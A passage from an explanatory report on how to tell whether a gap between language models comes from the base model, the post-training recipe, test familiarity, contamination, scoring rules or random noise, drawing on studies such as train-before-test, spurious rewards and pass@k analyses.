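*No Second Run* reports a larger-scale comparison, with identical SFT on six base models that have 26 to 35 billion parameters but activate only three or four billion per token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the highest base average, 76.7, followed by 801-30B-A3B at 73.1. After SFT, they still held the top two places on a set of 13 general tests, with 83.8 and 81.3. But on five more specialised tests, mainly of long documents and factual knowledge, 801 led Qwen by 28.7 to 20.5. The base model can therefore determine which model scores higher after the same SFT, but an overall base score isn't enough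 to predict which model will do better on a given kind of test.

### When the base score is a poor guide

One base model can be better prepared for further training than another even when both score the same. So if two base models have equal scores, we can't safely assume that post-training caused any later gap between them.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, produced this situation by changing one setting. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training:

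w ← w − γλw

where γ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Developers commonly use 0.1 for λ. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4B parameters with different values and then fine-tuned them all in the same way on a dozen tasks, including mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension.

A 1B model in the OLMo 2 design, trained on 140 tokens per parameter, had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with the usual weight decay and 2.706 with weight decay (λ) set to 1. The second model therefore gave the correct next token about 9% less probability on (geometric) average. Yet after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, it did noticeably better than the first, as did a third version with λ at 0.3, which also had a higher pretraining loss than the first. Stronger decay seems to leave information inside the model in a form that further training can use more easily. Han and colleagues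 found that a very simple classifier could identify the topic or mood of a text more accurately from the internal activity of models trained with stronger decay.

Base models with lower loss still tended to perform better after fine-tuning. But each group had at most ten models, and most groups had exceptions. When two base models have similar losses, loss is a weak predictor of which will perform better after fine-tuning.

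The developers of 801 saw something similar within a single pretraining run. They took 23 checkpoints, ran a small SFT on each, and compared the checkpoints' rankings before and after. The amount of SFT differed between earlier and later checkpoints, so they ranked the two groups separately. The correlation between the before and after rankings was 0.80 for the earlier 13 checkpoints and 0.44 for the later ten. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base score hardly moved, while the score after SFT rose from 70.5 to 72.9. They didn't repeat the SFT with other seeds, so the exact ranks of neighbouring checkpoints mean little, but the upward trend is less likely to be noise.

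They also describe how a model's score usually grows with the amount of SFT data, N:

score = b + k log₁₀(N / N₀)

Here N₀ is the amount at the first measurement, b is the score at that point, and k is the gain from each tenfold increase. Suppose one base starts at 50 and gains four points per tenfold increase, while another starts at 46 and gains eight. Their scores are equal at ten times the starting amount, and the second base is ahead beyond that. In a fixed-recipe test, the first base would therefore score higher with a short recipe and the second with a long one, so it is worth measuring at more than one point during the SFT.

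Pretraining loss becomes a much better guide when the models differ widely in how much pretraining they had. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where pretraining takes little compute and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5M to 1B parameters on records of human games. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. They ran the reinforcement learning on many checkpoints at each of four sizes, from 20M to 680M parameters.

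Among models of one size, those with more pretraining stayed ahead after SFT. After reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted the puzzle score very well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in strength. The fit was tightest where the models had received the most reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues sum up the pattern in a formula:

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. In the first part of the formula, a better-pretrained model scores higher at any given amount of reinforcement learning. In the second, each tenfold increase in C adds g points. Over the range tested, g was larger for models that had seen more pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the token count), so the same reinforcement learning improved their scores more. The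 formula stops being accurate as scores approach their ceiling.

Chess is a narrow domain with a vocabulary of 81 tokens, so the result may not carry over to language. To test this, the team repeated part of the experiment with a 1B language model trained mostly on mathematical text. They applied the same SFT and reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Again, checkpoints with lower loss scored higher afterward, and those with longer pretraining improved faster. This covers only one model size and one subject, but it makes the chess result more believable.

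The chess and weight-decay results don't really conflict. Training on twenty times as much data improves both the loss and what the model can do, while changing weight decay can improve one and worsen the other. Two released models from different developers differ in both the amount of training data and settings such as weight decay, and their losses often aren't comparable because the models split text into different tokens.

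### Which problems post-training improves

The evidence so far concerns overall scores. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tests whether different recipes applied to the same base model improve the same individual problems. The study covers 18 post-training runs, mostly public models from different groups. Eight start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Duan focused on competition problems that the starting model solved only occasionally, in at most about one attempt in ten, and measured how much each run raised the success rate.

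To see how well the runs agree, Duan split those on one base into two halves, averaged the gains within each half, and correlated the two averages across problems. If the correlation between the halves is r, the reliability of the average over all the runs is

R = 2r / (1 + r)

and √R is the highest correlation with that average that any prediction could be expected to reach. Halves that correlate at 0.67, for example, give an R of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.90. The actual ceilings were 0.89 and 0.90, counting only runs that didn't descend from one another. On average, then, separate groups with separate recipes ended up improving much the same problems.

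The gains were much less similar between the two starting models. On 152 problems that both could sometimes solve, the average gains correlated at only 0.25 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.42). Which problems improve therefore depends heavily on the starting model. Topic, answer type and the other visible features of a problem barely predicted its gain.

The recipe still matters. The high ceilings describe averages over several runs. In any single run, only 28% to 36% of the variation between problems was shared with the other runs, and most of the rest was particular to that run. Average gains also differed between runs, ranging from 1.5 to 7.6 points on Qwen2.5-Math. The starting model seems to strongly affect which problems the finished model can learn to solve, and the recipe seems to strongly affect how many of them it does solve.

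DeepSeek made its distilled model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on long worked answers, so the two starting points share their pretraining and differ in an earlier round of post-training. Duan also let the distilled models write up to 31,744 tokens per answer and the others only 3,072, the most their design allows, which probably changed which problems they could solve. The correlation of 0.25 is good evidence that a model's state before the last stage matters, but not that pretraining rather than post-training creates that state.

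### Crediting a gap to post-training

These results make the base model a plausible cause of the mathematics gap between Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With either Meta's recipe or Tülu 3's, Llama scored about 26 points below Qwen on MATH. Changing only the mid-training mix shifted Olmo 3 7B's score by more than that on a similar group of tests. A difference between base models can therefore be large enough to explain the gap, though this doesn't prove that it does.

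A performance gap that appears only after post-training may still come from the base models rather than the recipe. NVIDIA's best two base models performed equally well until SFT, and its better SFT data helped the models with reasoning data in their pretraining almost three times as much as those without it. So if a developer reports that new post-training added ten points, another team that uses the same recipe on a different base model may gain considerably less or more.

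Comparisons should treat the amount of instruction, reasoning and agent data in the base model's training as a separate factor when developers disclose it. Otherwise the answer depends on where each company draws the line between base training and post-training. If a company moved a billion tokens of worked solutions from SFT into mid-training, their effect would be attributed to the base model instead of post-training, even though the model had learned from the same data.

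This evidence is limited. Most of the models have 8B parameters or fewer, and the studies mainly test mathematics, code and chess, where it is easy to target pretraining data and check answers. They hardly test robustness. Because pretraining is expensive, a typical comparison has two to six base models and one run of each, and the comparison at around 30B parameters uses only light SFT. A long, current recipe with SFT, DPO and extended reinforcement learning might narrow the differences between strong base models, though the chess results suggest it could also widen them.

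## Check test familiarity, answer format and noise

Swapping base models or recipes can explain a performance gap only if the test itself didn't produce the whole gap. One model may have been trained on similar questions, or on the benchmark questions themselves. A model may also have lost marks for its answer format, or scored higher by chance.

Test familiarity and contamination are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A model becomes familiar with a test by training on similar questions. Contamination means it has trained on the test questions themselves and may have memorised the answers. Writing new questions removes contamination, but the new questions usually keep the old format, so familiarity still helps. Giving every model the same practice evens out familiarity but doesn't remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the answers.

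### The same practice for old and new models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much familiarity matters by comparing older models with newer ones. From about late 2023, developers' reports began to mention putting instruction data into pretraining, rewriting pretraining text as questions and answers, or choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers don't consider any of this cheating, but it gives newer models more practice. They split 56 base models, from 70M to 70B parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023, and fitted a formula to their scores:

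A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy, and r is the accuracy of pure guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU's four options.
- C is pretraining compute, estimated as 6ND.
- cₑ is the logarithm of the compute at which models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the first term is zero.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each further step in log C.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.
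- ε is the random variation that the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose α is 0.2 for each tenfold increase in compute and θ is 0.07. An older model with ten times the threshold compute should then score 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 on MMLU, and a newer model with the same compute should score 0.45 + 0.07 = 0.52.

The fitted gap between newer and older models, θ, was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models on the same task data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models, many of which had started at the level of guessing, improved a great deal, and the newer ones much less. The gap shrank to about half a point on both tests.

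| Comparison, at equal pretraining compute | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older base models with and without task training | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older instruction-tuned models | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

*Gaps in points from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, before and after every model got the same task training. The "after" columns give the size of the gap, whichever group was ahead.*

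The second row shows a test of whether practice explains the newer models' lead. If it does, practice alone should give older models a similar lead. The researchers trained a copy of each larger pre-2023-cutoff model for one pass over the task data and left the original unchanged. The trained copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outperformed the older ones. When both groups then received the full task training, the lead disappeared again.

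Contamination could still explain those results, so the researchers also changed the format of a test while keeping its content. ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it finds the most probable continuation, without showing it the options side by side. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by 0.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither difference was significant. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised questions should have helped under both formats. When the researchers scored MMLU by continuation instead, its gap fell to 0.8 points. The newer models evidently hadn't learned much more of what MMLU is supposed to measure, but they were better at multiple choice.

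The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Hundreds of thousands of worked problems probably teach some mathematics as well as a format, so a newer model that had seen similar data may really have been better at arithmetic. Equal scores after training show that such data can close the gap, but not that the models were equally good at arithmetic beforehand.

The adjustment also depends on how well the practice matches the test. On MMLU-Pro, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4 and remained significant. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 to 1.6 and was no longer significant. A small lead also remained on the hardest MATH problems (1.3 points, down from 1.6), which use far more mathematical notation than the practice set.

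### Same size, different year

Instruction tuning doesn't remove the advantage of newer models. Among the 36 instruction-tuned models in the last row of the table, the newer ones led by 6 points on MMLU and 15 on GSM8K before the adjustment. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that developers tuned early chat models mainly to please people in conversation, but later tuned models to raise benchmark scores too. A newer post-training recipe can therefore look better partly because its developers had the benchmark in mind.

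Their formula compares models at equal compute, not equal size. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are about the same size, but by the 6ND estimate the newer model had almost nine times the compute. Giving both models the same practice doesn't remove that difference. The study found that Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which had similar compute and almost nine times the parameters. When two models of the same size come from different years, the newer one's lead may come from a combination of more pretraining, more practice and better post-training, and a train-before-test comparison only adjusts for the practice.

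Equal practice can also change which model looks best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks and then ranked them on each test. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

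The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time without the training and 88% with it.

On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the base model Qwen2.5-14B ranked second and its instruction-tuned version ranked 24th. After both were trained on the task, they ranked third and fourth. Instruction tuning is very unlikely to have erased the facts if light fine-tuning could reduce the gap to one place, so the original gap probably came mostly from how the instruction-tuned model answered.

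Zhang and colleagues call a model's score after extra training its "potential", and they recommend using it to choose a model to adapt. The score without that training still matters to anyone who will use the model as released. The method can also be impractical, because many benchmarks have no training set and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

### Does a 27-point gain survive equal practice?

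Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the same idea to post-training recipes for reasoning. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and several models that other teams had made from it by SFT or reinforcement learning. These variants beat the base model by an average of 27.07 points in published scores.

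Ordinary fine-tuning was an awkward way to even out practice here, because the choice of data mattered too much. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the 1.5B version on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, varied by over 16 points. They therefore used reinforcement learning in two stages:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected form of answer.
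2. The model practises on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. It writes 32 answers to each question, and the most common final answer counts as correct.

If 20 of a model's 32 attempts at a question give the answer 14, the second stage of training makes those 20 more likely, whether or not 14 is right. This stage therefore mostly makes a model more consistent. It also depends on the first stage. On a medical benchmark, a 1.5B model that skipped the first stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

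After all the models went through both stages, the average gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its variants almost vanished, and the base model beat several of them. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

To check whether models improved only on the questions they had trained on, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of the MATH-500 questions, without the answers, and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not just learned those particular questions. But the two halves have the same style and difficulty, so the check doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of mathematics.

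A more serious objection is that this adjustment is itself post-training. It uses GRPO, the same kind of reinforcement learning that produced several of the variants. Because the base model caught up only after post-training of its own, the experiment can't show that post-training made no difference to the original scores. It does show that a single labelled answer and some practice were enough to get most of the gain. This undermines the claim that one team's elaborate training method was special, but it is still consistent with the variants having scored higher because they had post-training and the base model had none. A user also still gets more correct answers from the variant than from the unadjusted base model.

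The size of the reduction is also uncertain because Wang and Heckel took the "before" scores from other papers and ran the "after" tests themselves. In their results for a Llama 3.2 3B model adapted to mathematics, the starting model's MATH-500 score rose from 0.6 to 40.5, while the score of a version with reinforcement learning fell from 50.0 to 46.3. The gap shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8, but some of that change may not come from practice. The score of 0.6 almost certainly reflects answers in the wrong form, and the fall from 50.0 may mean that the extra practice hurt the model or that the two sets of tests used different conditions.

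The method may not be equally fair to all model families either. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested each of its two ingredients, learning from one example and learning from majority votes, on ten models. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for Llama and OLMo. A Qwen model and a Llama model may therefore gain very different amounts from the same two stages. This is less of a problem when all the models come from one base, as Wang and Heckel's Qwen models did.

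### Memorised questions and random rewards

Contamination also affects the Qwen models' mathematics scores. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
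| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Percentage of problems completed exactly, from Wu and colleagues.*

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of each problem, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Nobody can reliably solve a problem without reading all of it, so the model must have seen many of these problems in training. It could not complete problems from the two newest tests. Contamination may therefore explain part of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's 26-point lead over the Llama 3.1 8B models on MATH, though its lead on other mathematics tests suggests that it was also better at mathematics.

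Contamination may also have distorted research on post-training, because many teams tested their methods on these models. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| An incorrect answer that the model often gave | 24.1 | 10.2 |
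| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box, as the prompt requested | 13.8 | 10.3 |

*Gains in points, from Shao and colleagues.*

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly gained nothing or got worse with meaningless rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the training data of every model in the study, rewards other than the correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

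Random rewards should cancel out, since they raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it. GRPO's limits on updates may upset this balance. If the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's current probability, a token at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops that token from becoming more likely. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and both can take effect. If this explanation is right, random rewards reinforce whatever the model already strongly tends to do.

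Researchers disagree about what that was in Qwen's case. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of reasoning in Python code that it can't run. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained such code, and 60.9% of these were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with meaningless rewards, the share with code rose to 90% or more. If both success rates had stayed fixed, an increase from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score from 49.4 to 57.6, a gain of about 8 points, and an increase to 100% would have added 11.5 points. More frequent code can therefore explain at most about half of the 21-point gain, unless the training also made each kind of answer more accurate.

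Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains mainly to memory. They generated new arithmetic problems with long chains of operations, which no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's results, random rewards improved them unreliably or not at all, and rewards for wrong answers soon ruined them. This fits the memory explanation, but the new problems also differ from MATH in testing only calculation, and the reward gave partial credit for near misses instead of a plain 1 or 0. New competition problems would have been a closer comparison.

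More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination from overlap within the MATH dataset. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, also cites evidence that the cap's effect is too small to matter and that random rewards can help models other than Qwen. The review considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, caps and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Its explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behavior, which random updates sometimes reinforce.

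Whichever explanation is right, a 20-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is no evidence that a new recipe is good, because random rewards would have raised the score about as much. A team can check whether its recipe is better than that by running it again with random rewards, on a recent test and on at least one other model family.

### One model, two scores

Scoring rules can create a gap between equally capable models or hide a real one. Programs that score GSM8K typically offer two rules. Strict matching counts an answer only if it appears in the required format, such as after a particular marker. Flexible matching takes the last number in the response as the answer, whatever the format.

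The 3B model in Li's study is an extreme case, scoring 62.9% under flexible matching but only 10.7% under strict matching. The 1.5B model scored 31.2% under strict matching, so anyone relying on that rule would conclude that doubling the size lowered the score by 20 points. The choice of matching rule can even change whether post-training seems to help. SFT raised the 3B model's strict score by 7.7 points, to 18.4%. But its flexible score after SFT was about 26 points higher than its strict one, which puts it in the mid-40s, well below the original 62.9%.

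Flexible matching can reward a number that is right by accident. Wu and colleagues, for example, found that Llama reached the correct answer to one AIME 2025 problem through faulty reasoning. The strict score is the relevant one when a product passes the model's answers to another program that needs the exact format. A large difference between the two scores means that the strict score mostly measures formatting.

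Prompts can have effects just as large. Shao and colleagues found that a prompt unrelated to the task sometimes gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a high score before any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one such prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

A chat template, the fixed layout that marks each speaker's turn, can also lower a base model's score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored substantially lower with Qwen's official template, which they had not learned to use. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored high enough before reinforcement learning that much of the apparent gain from that training looked like adaptation to the template.

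Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem when they compared the results in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with official or standardised test results. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was significantly too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when properly evaluated. The likely causes include poor prompts, faulty answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are) and different limits on answer length. Someone who takes a "before" score from such a paper will credit post-training with an improvement that a better prompt would have produced without any training.

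Length limits matter most for models that write out long reasoning. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Olmo 3 7B Think used about 19,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2025. Wang and Heckel allowed 3,072 tokens, which suits Qwen2.5-Math but would cut off many of Olmo's answers. A low limit shared by all models favors those that write less, while a high one favors long reasoning and hides how many tokens it uses. Reporting scores at two limits, with the share of unfinished answers at each, would show whether a gap comes from reasoning ability or from the token limit.

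### How much of a gap is luck?

Most reasoning models choose their words partly at random, so they can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. If a model has a probability pᵢ of solving question i, and the test has n questions, the standard deviation of its score between runs is

s = √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / n

A model with an even chance of solving each of AIME's 30 questions would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points in its score between runs. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, it would be 2.2 points. A model that always solved the same half of the questions and failed the rest would have a standard deviation of zero, and real models are somewhere in between. Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation by √k, so 32 runs would reduce the 9.1 points to 1.6.

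*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024. One more correct answer on that test adds more than three points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can look different.

Scores in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison of reasoning models vary much less. Standard deviations on ZebraLogic and IFEval are typically below one point, so the comparison can separate models that differ by several points. AIME needs more repeated runs. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation* tested Olmo 3 7B Think three times on AIME 2025, averaging eight attempts per question each time, and got 66.7, 64.2 and 65.8. On a similar competition, the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B ranged from 20.4 to 27.1.

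Extra runs don't make up for a small number of questions. Over the same three seeds, Olmo averaged about 70 on AIME 2024, 66 on AIME 2025 and 71 on AIME 2026, although the model was exactly the same. To judge whether one model would also beat another on new questions, we can take the difference between their success rates on each question, dᵢ, and calculate

standard error = (standard deviation of dᵢ) / √n

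OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B beat OpenThinker3 7B by 15.9 points on AIME 2025. Random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain that gap, given 32 attempts per question. But if the dᵢ had a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error would be 6.4 points, and the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 3 to 28 points. We could then be fairly confident about which model was better at problems of this kind, but not about how much better.

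Training adds randomness that retesting the same model doesn't reveal. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35B model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed.

| Seed | Average score | Logic | Answers without the required answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

*Scores from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*.*

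The average varied by 7.7 points, more than any change of data or recipe in the study produced. The weakest run also left out the answer line far more often than the others, so bad luck in training may have lowered its score partly by affecting its formatting. The spread is unusually large, and it comes from fine-tuning a small set of added weights on a model that activates only some of its parameters at a time. The five 8B runs of Tülu 3's SFT stage differed by only 0.3 points. But with one training run per recipe, researchers can't tell whether their own scores would vary by a little or a lot.

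### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Run both models in the same test framework instead of copying scores from papers. Try a few reasonable prompts for each, with and without a chat template where that makes sense, and choose between them on practice questions rather than on the test.
2. Mark the answers under a strict and a flexible rule, and read some of the failures. If the gap appears under only one rule, it is probably about format.
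3. Set the length limit high enough that nearly all answers finish, and give the share that don't. Add a lower limit if cost matters.
4. Repeat the test until the run-to-run error is small compared with the gap. Then calculate the standard error over questions, and prefer a test with hundreds of them.
5. Include a test that people wrote after both models had finished training. If the gap shrinks a lot there, suspect contamination, but check first that the new test isn't simply too hard for both.
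6. Give both models the same task training, with the settings tuned equally well for each, and score them on questions they haven't practised. Keep the scores from before and after.
7. If the comparison involves new training runs, repeat them with at least three seeds.

If a gap disappears at step 6, the higher-scoring model may still be more useful to someone who will use it as released. But the gap is poor evidence of better reasoning, and the practice that produced it could have come from pretraining, mid-training or post-training.

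## Decide whether post-training added ability or made it easier to use

Suppose a gap remains in a fair test and we can trace it to post-training. Post-training may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. In the second case, the ability came from pretraining, so it is less clear what "post-training explains the gap" means.

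### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a good assistant by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

Nathan Lambert, the first author of the Tülu 3 paper, accepts the first half of this but not the word "superficial". In the Interconnects newsletter article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behavior that the base model already has, including long chains of reasoning as well as style. His main example is OLMoE, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its first Instruct version averaged 35 on the team's post-training tests and its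 second averaged 48, although the team had left most of the pretraining unchanged.

The OLMoE example is weaker evidence than it looks. Lambert counts mid-training as part of post-training, so some of the 13 points may come from changes to the base model. And even if most of the pretraining stayed the same, and so didn't cause the improvement, new training data could have added an ability the model didn't already have.

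The main reply, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), found that scores on tasks such as mathematics kept rising with more fine-tuning examples instead of levelling off after a few. Raghavendra, its first author, later reported from more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs across this paper and a follow-up that a small amount of SFT teaches a model to reason in several steps, though not always correctly. More SFT improves accuracy, but the gains are small for what the data costs. Lambert agrees that post-training can teach new skills, but considers it far more efficient to draw out existing ones. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can beat SFT on millions of worked solutions, which would be surprising if the model were learning mathematics from scratch.

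Both sides were arguing without an agreed measure of how much post-training adds. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one:

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ using the model's weights

The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of added weights, all compressed. If a very short program is enough for a model to score high, the model must already have had most of what the task needs. For example, before mid-training, Olmo 3 32B scored below 30% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised that to 72.2%.

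They also compared models before and after post-training. With random weights, the best score they could get from Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K was 1.1%. The pretrained model could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about five million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little. Here, post-training mostly made a good score easy to reach.

Post-training also raised the best score. For SmolLM3, a 3B model, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. None of the short or long programs that the researchers tried on the pretrained model reached the higher scores. They may have missed better programs, though, because nobody can compute the true minimum length. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so some of the improvement may come from practice on those kinds of tasks.

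*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used a different definition, counting as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its output layer. By that definition, superficial changes were enough for safety and for avoiding toxic text, but they explained only part of the improvement in mathematics and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that adjusting the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. How much of post-training looks superficial therefore depends partly on which adjustments the definition allows.

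### How a model can win at one attempt and lose at 256

Pass@k offers a more direct test. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Take a test of ten problems. The base model solves six of them 20% of the time and the other four 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first six 60% of the time and never solves the other four.

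| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 36.0 |
| 8 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| 16 | 69.4 | 60.0 |
| 256 | 99.8 | 60.0 |

*Invented example, pass@k in per cent.*

The trained model is almost three times as likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but it solves fewer of the problems when both models get many attempts. If training had only made existing successes more frequent, without losing any, both models would solve the same number of problems given enough attempts. If it had added new ability, the trained model would stay ahead.

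Both successes and failures can be misleading when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of guessing the right one in 256 attempts and would almost certainly guess it in 8,192. Models don't guess evenly, but a correct final answer after thousands of attempts is still weak evidence of correct reasoning. A model that fails a problem in all 256 attempts might still solve it up to about 1.2% of the time (the 95% upper limit), which is enough for later training to build on.

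### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to base models and RLVR-trained versions of them. Their mathematics tests covered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 models from 7B to 32B. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. At 32B, the base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems.

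The same thing happened during one training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256 on problems similar to the training set.

To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to the AIME 2024 problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. One of the seven problems was too ambiguous to judge, and the base model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the other six. They found the same pattern on coding problems, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer must pass every test. They conclude that the base models were already capable of the trained models' reasoning. They also argue that the base model assigns high probability to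 the trained model's solutions, but their evidence for this comes from only two problems.

Averages can also hide which problems a model has gained or lost, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset once with SFT and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Minerva, 272 questions | Correct at 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts | Questions gained | Questions lost |
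|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 63.2 | – | – |
| SFT | 36.0 | 66.9 | 28 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.8 | 55.2 | 12 | 34 |

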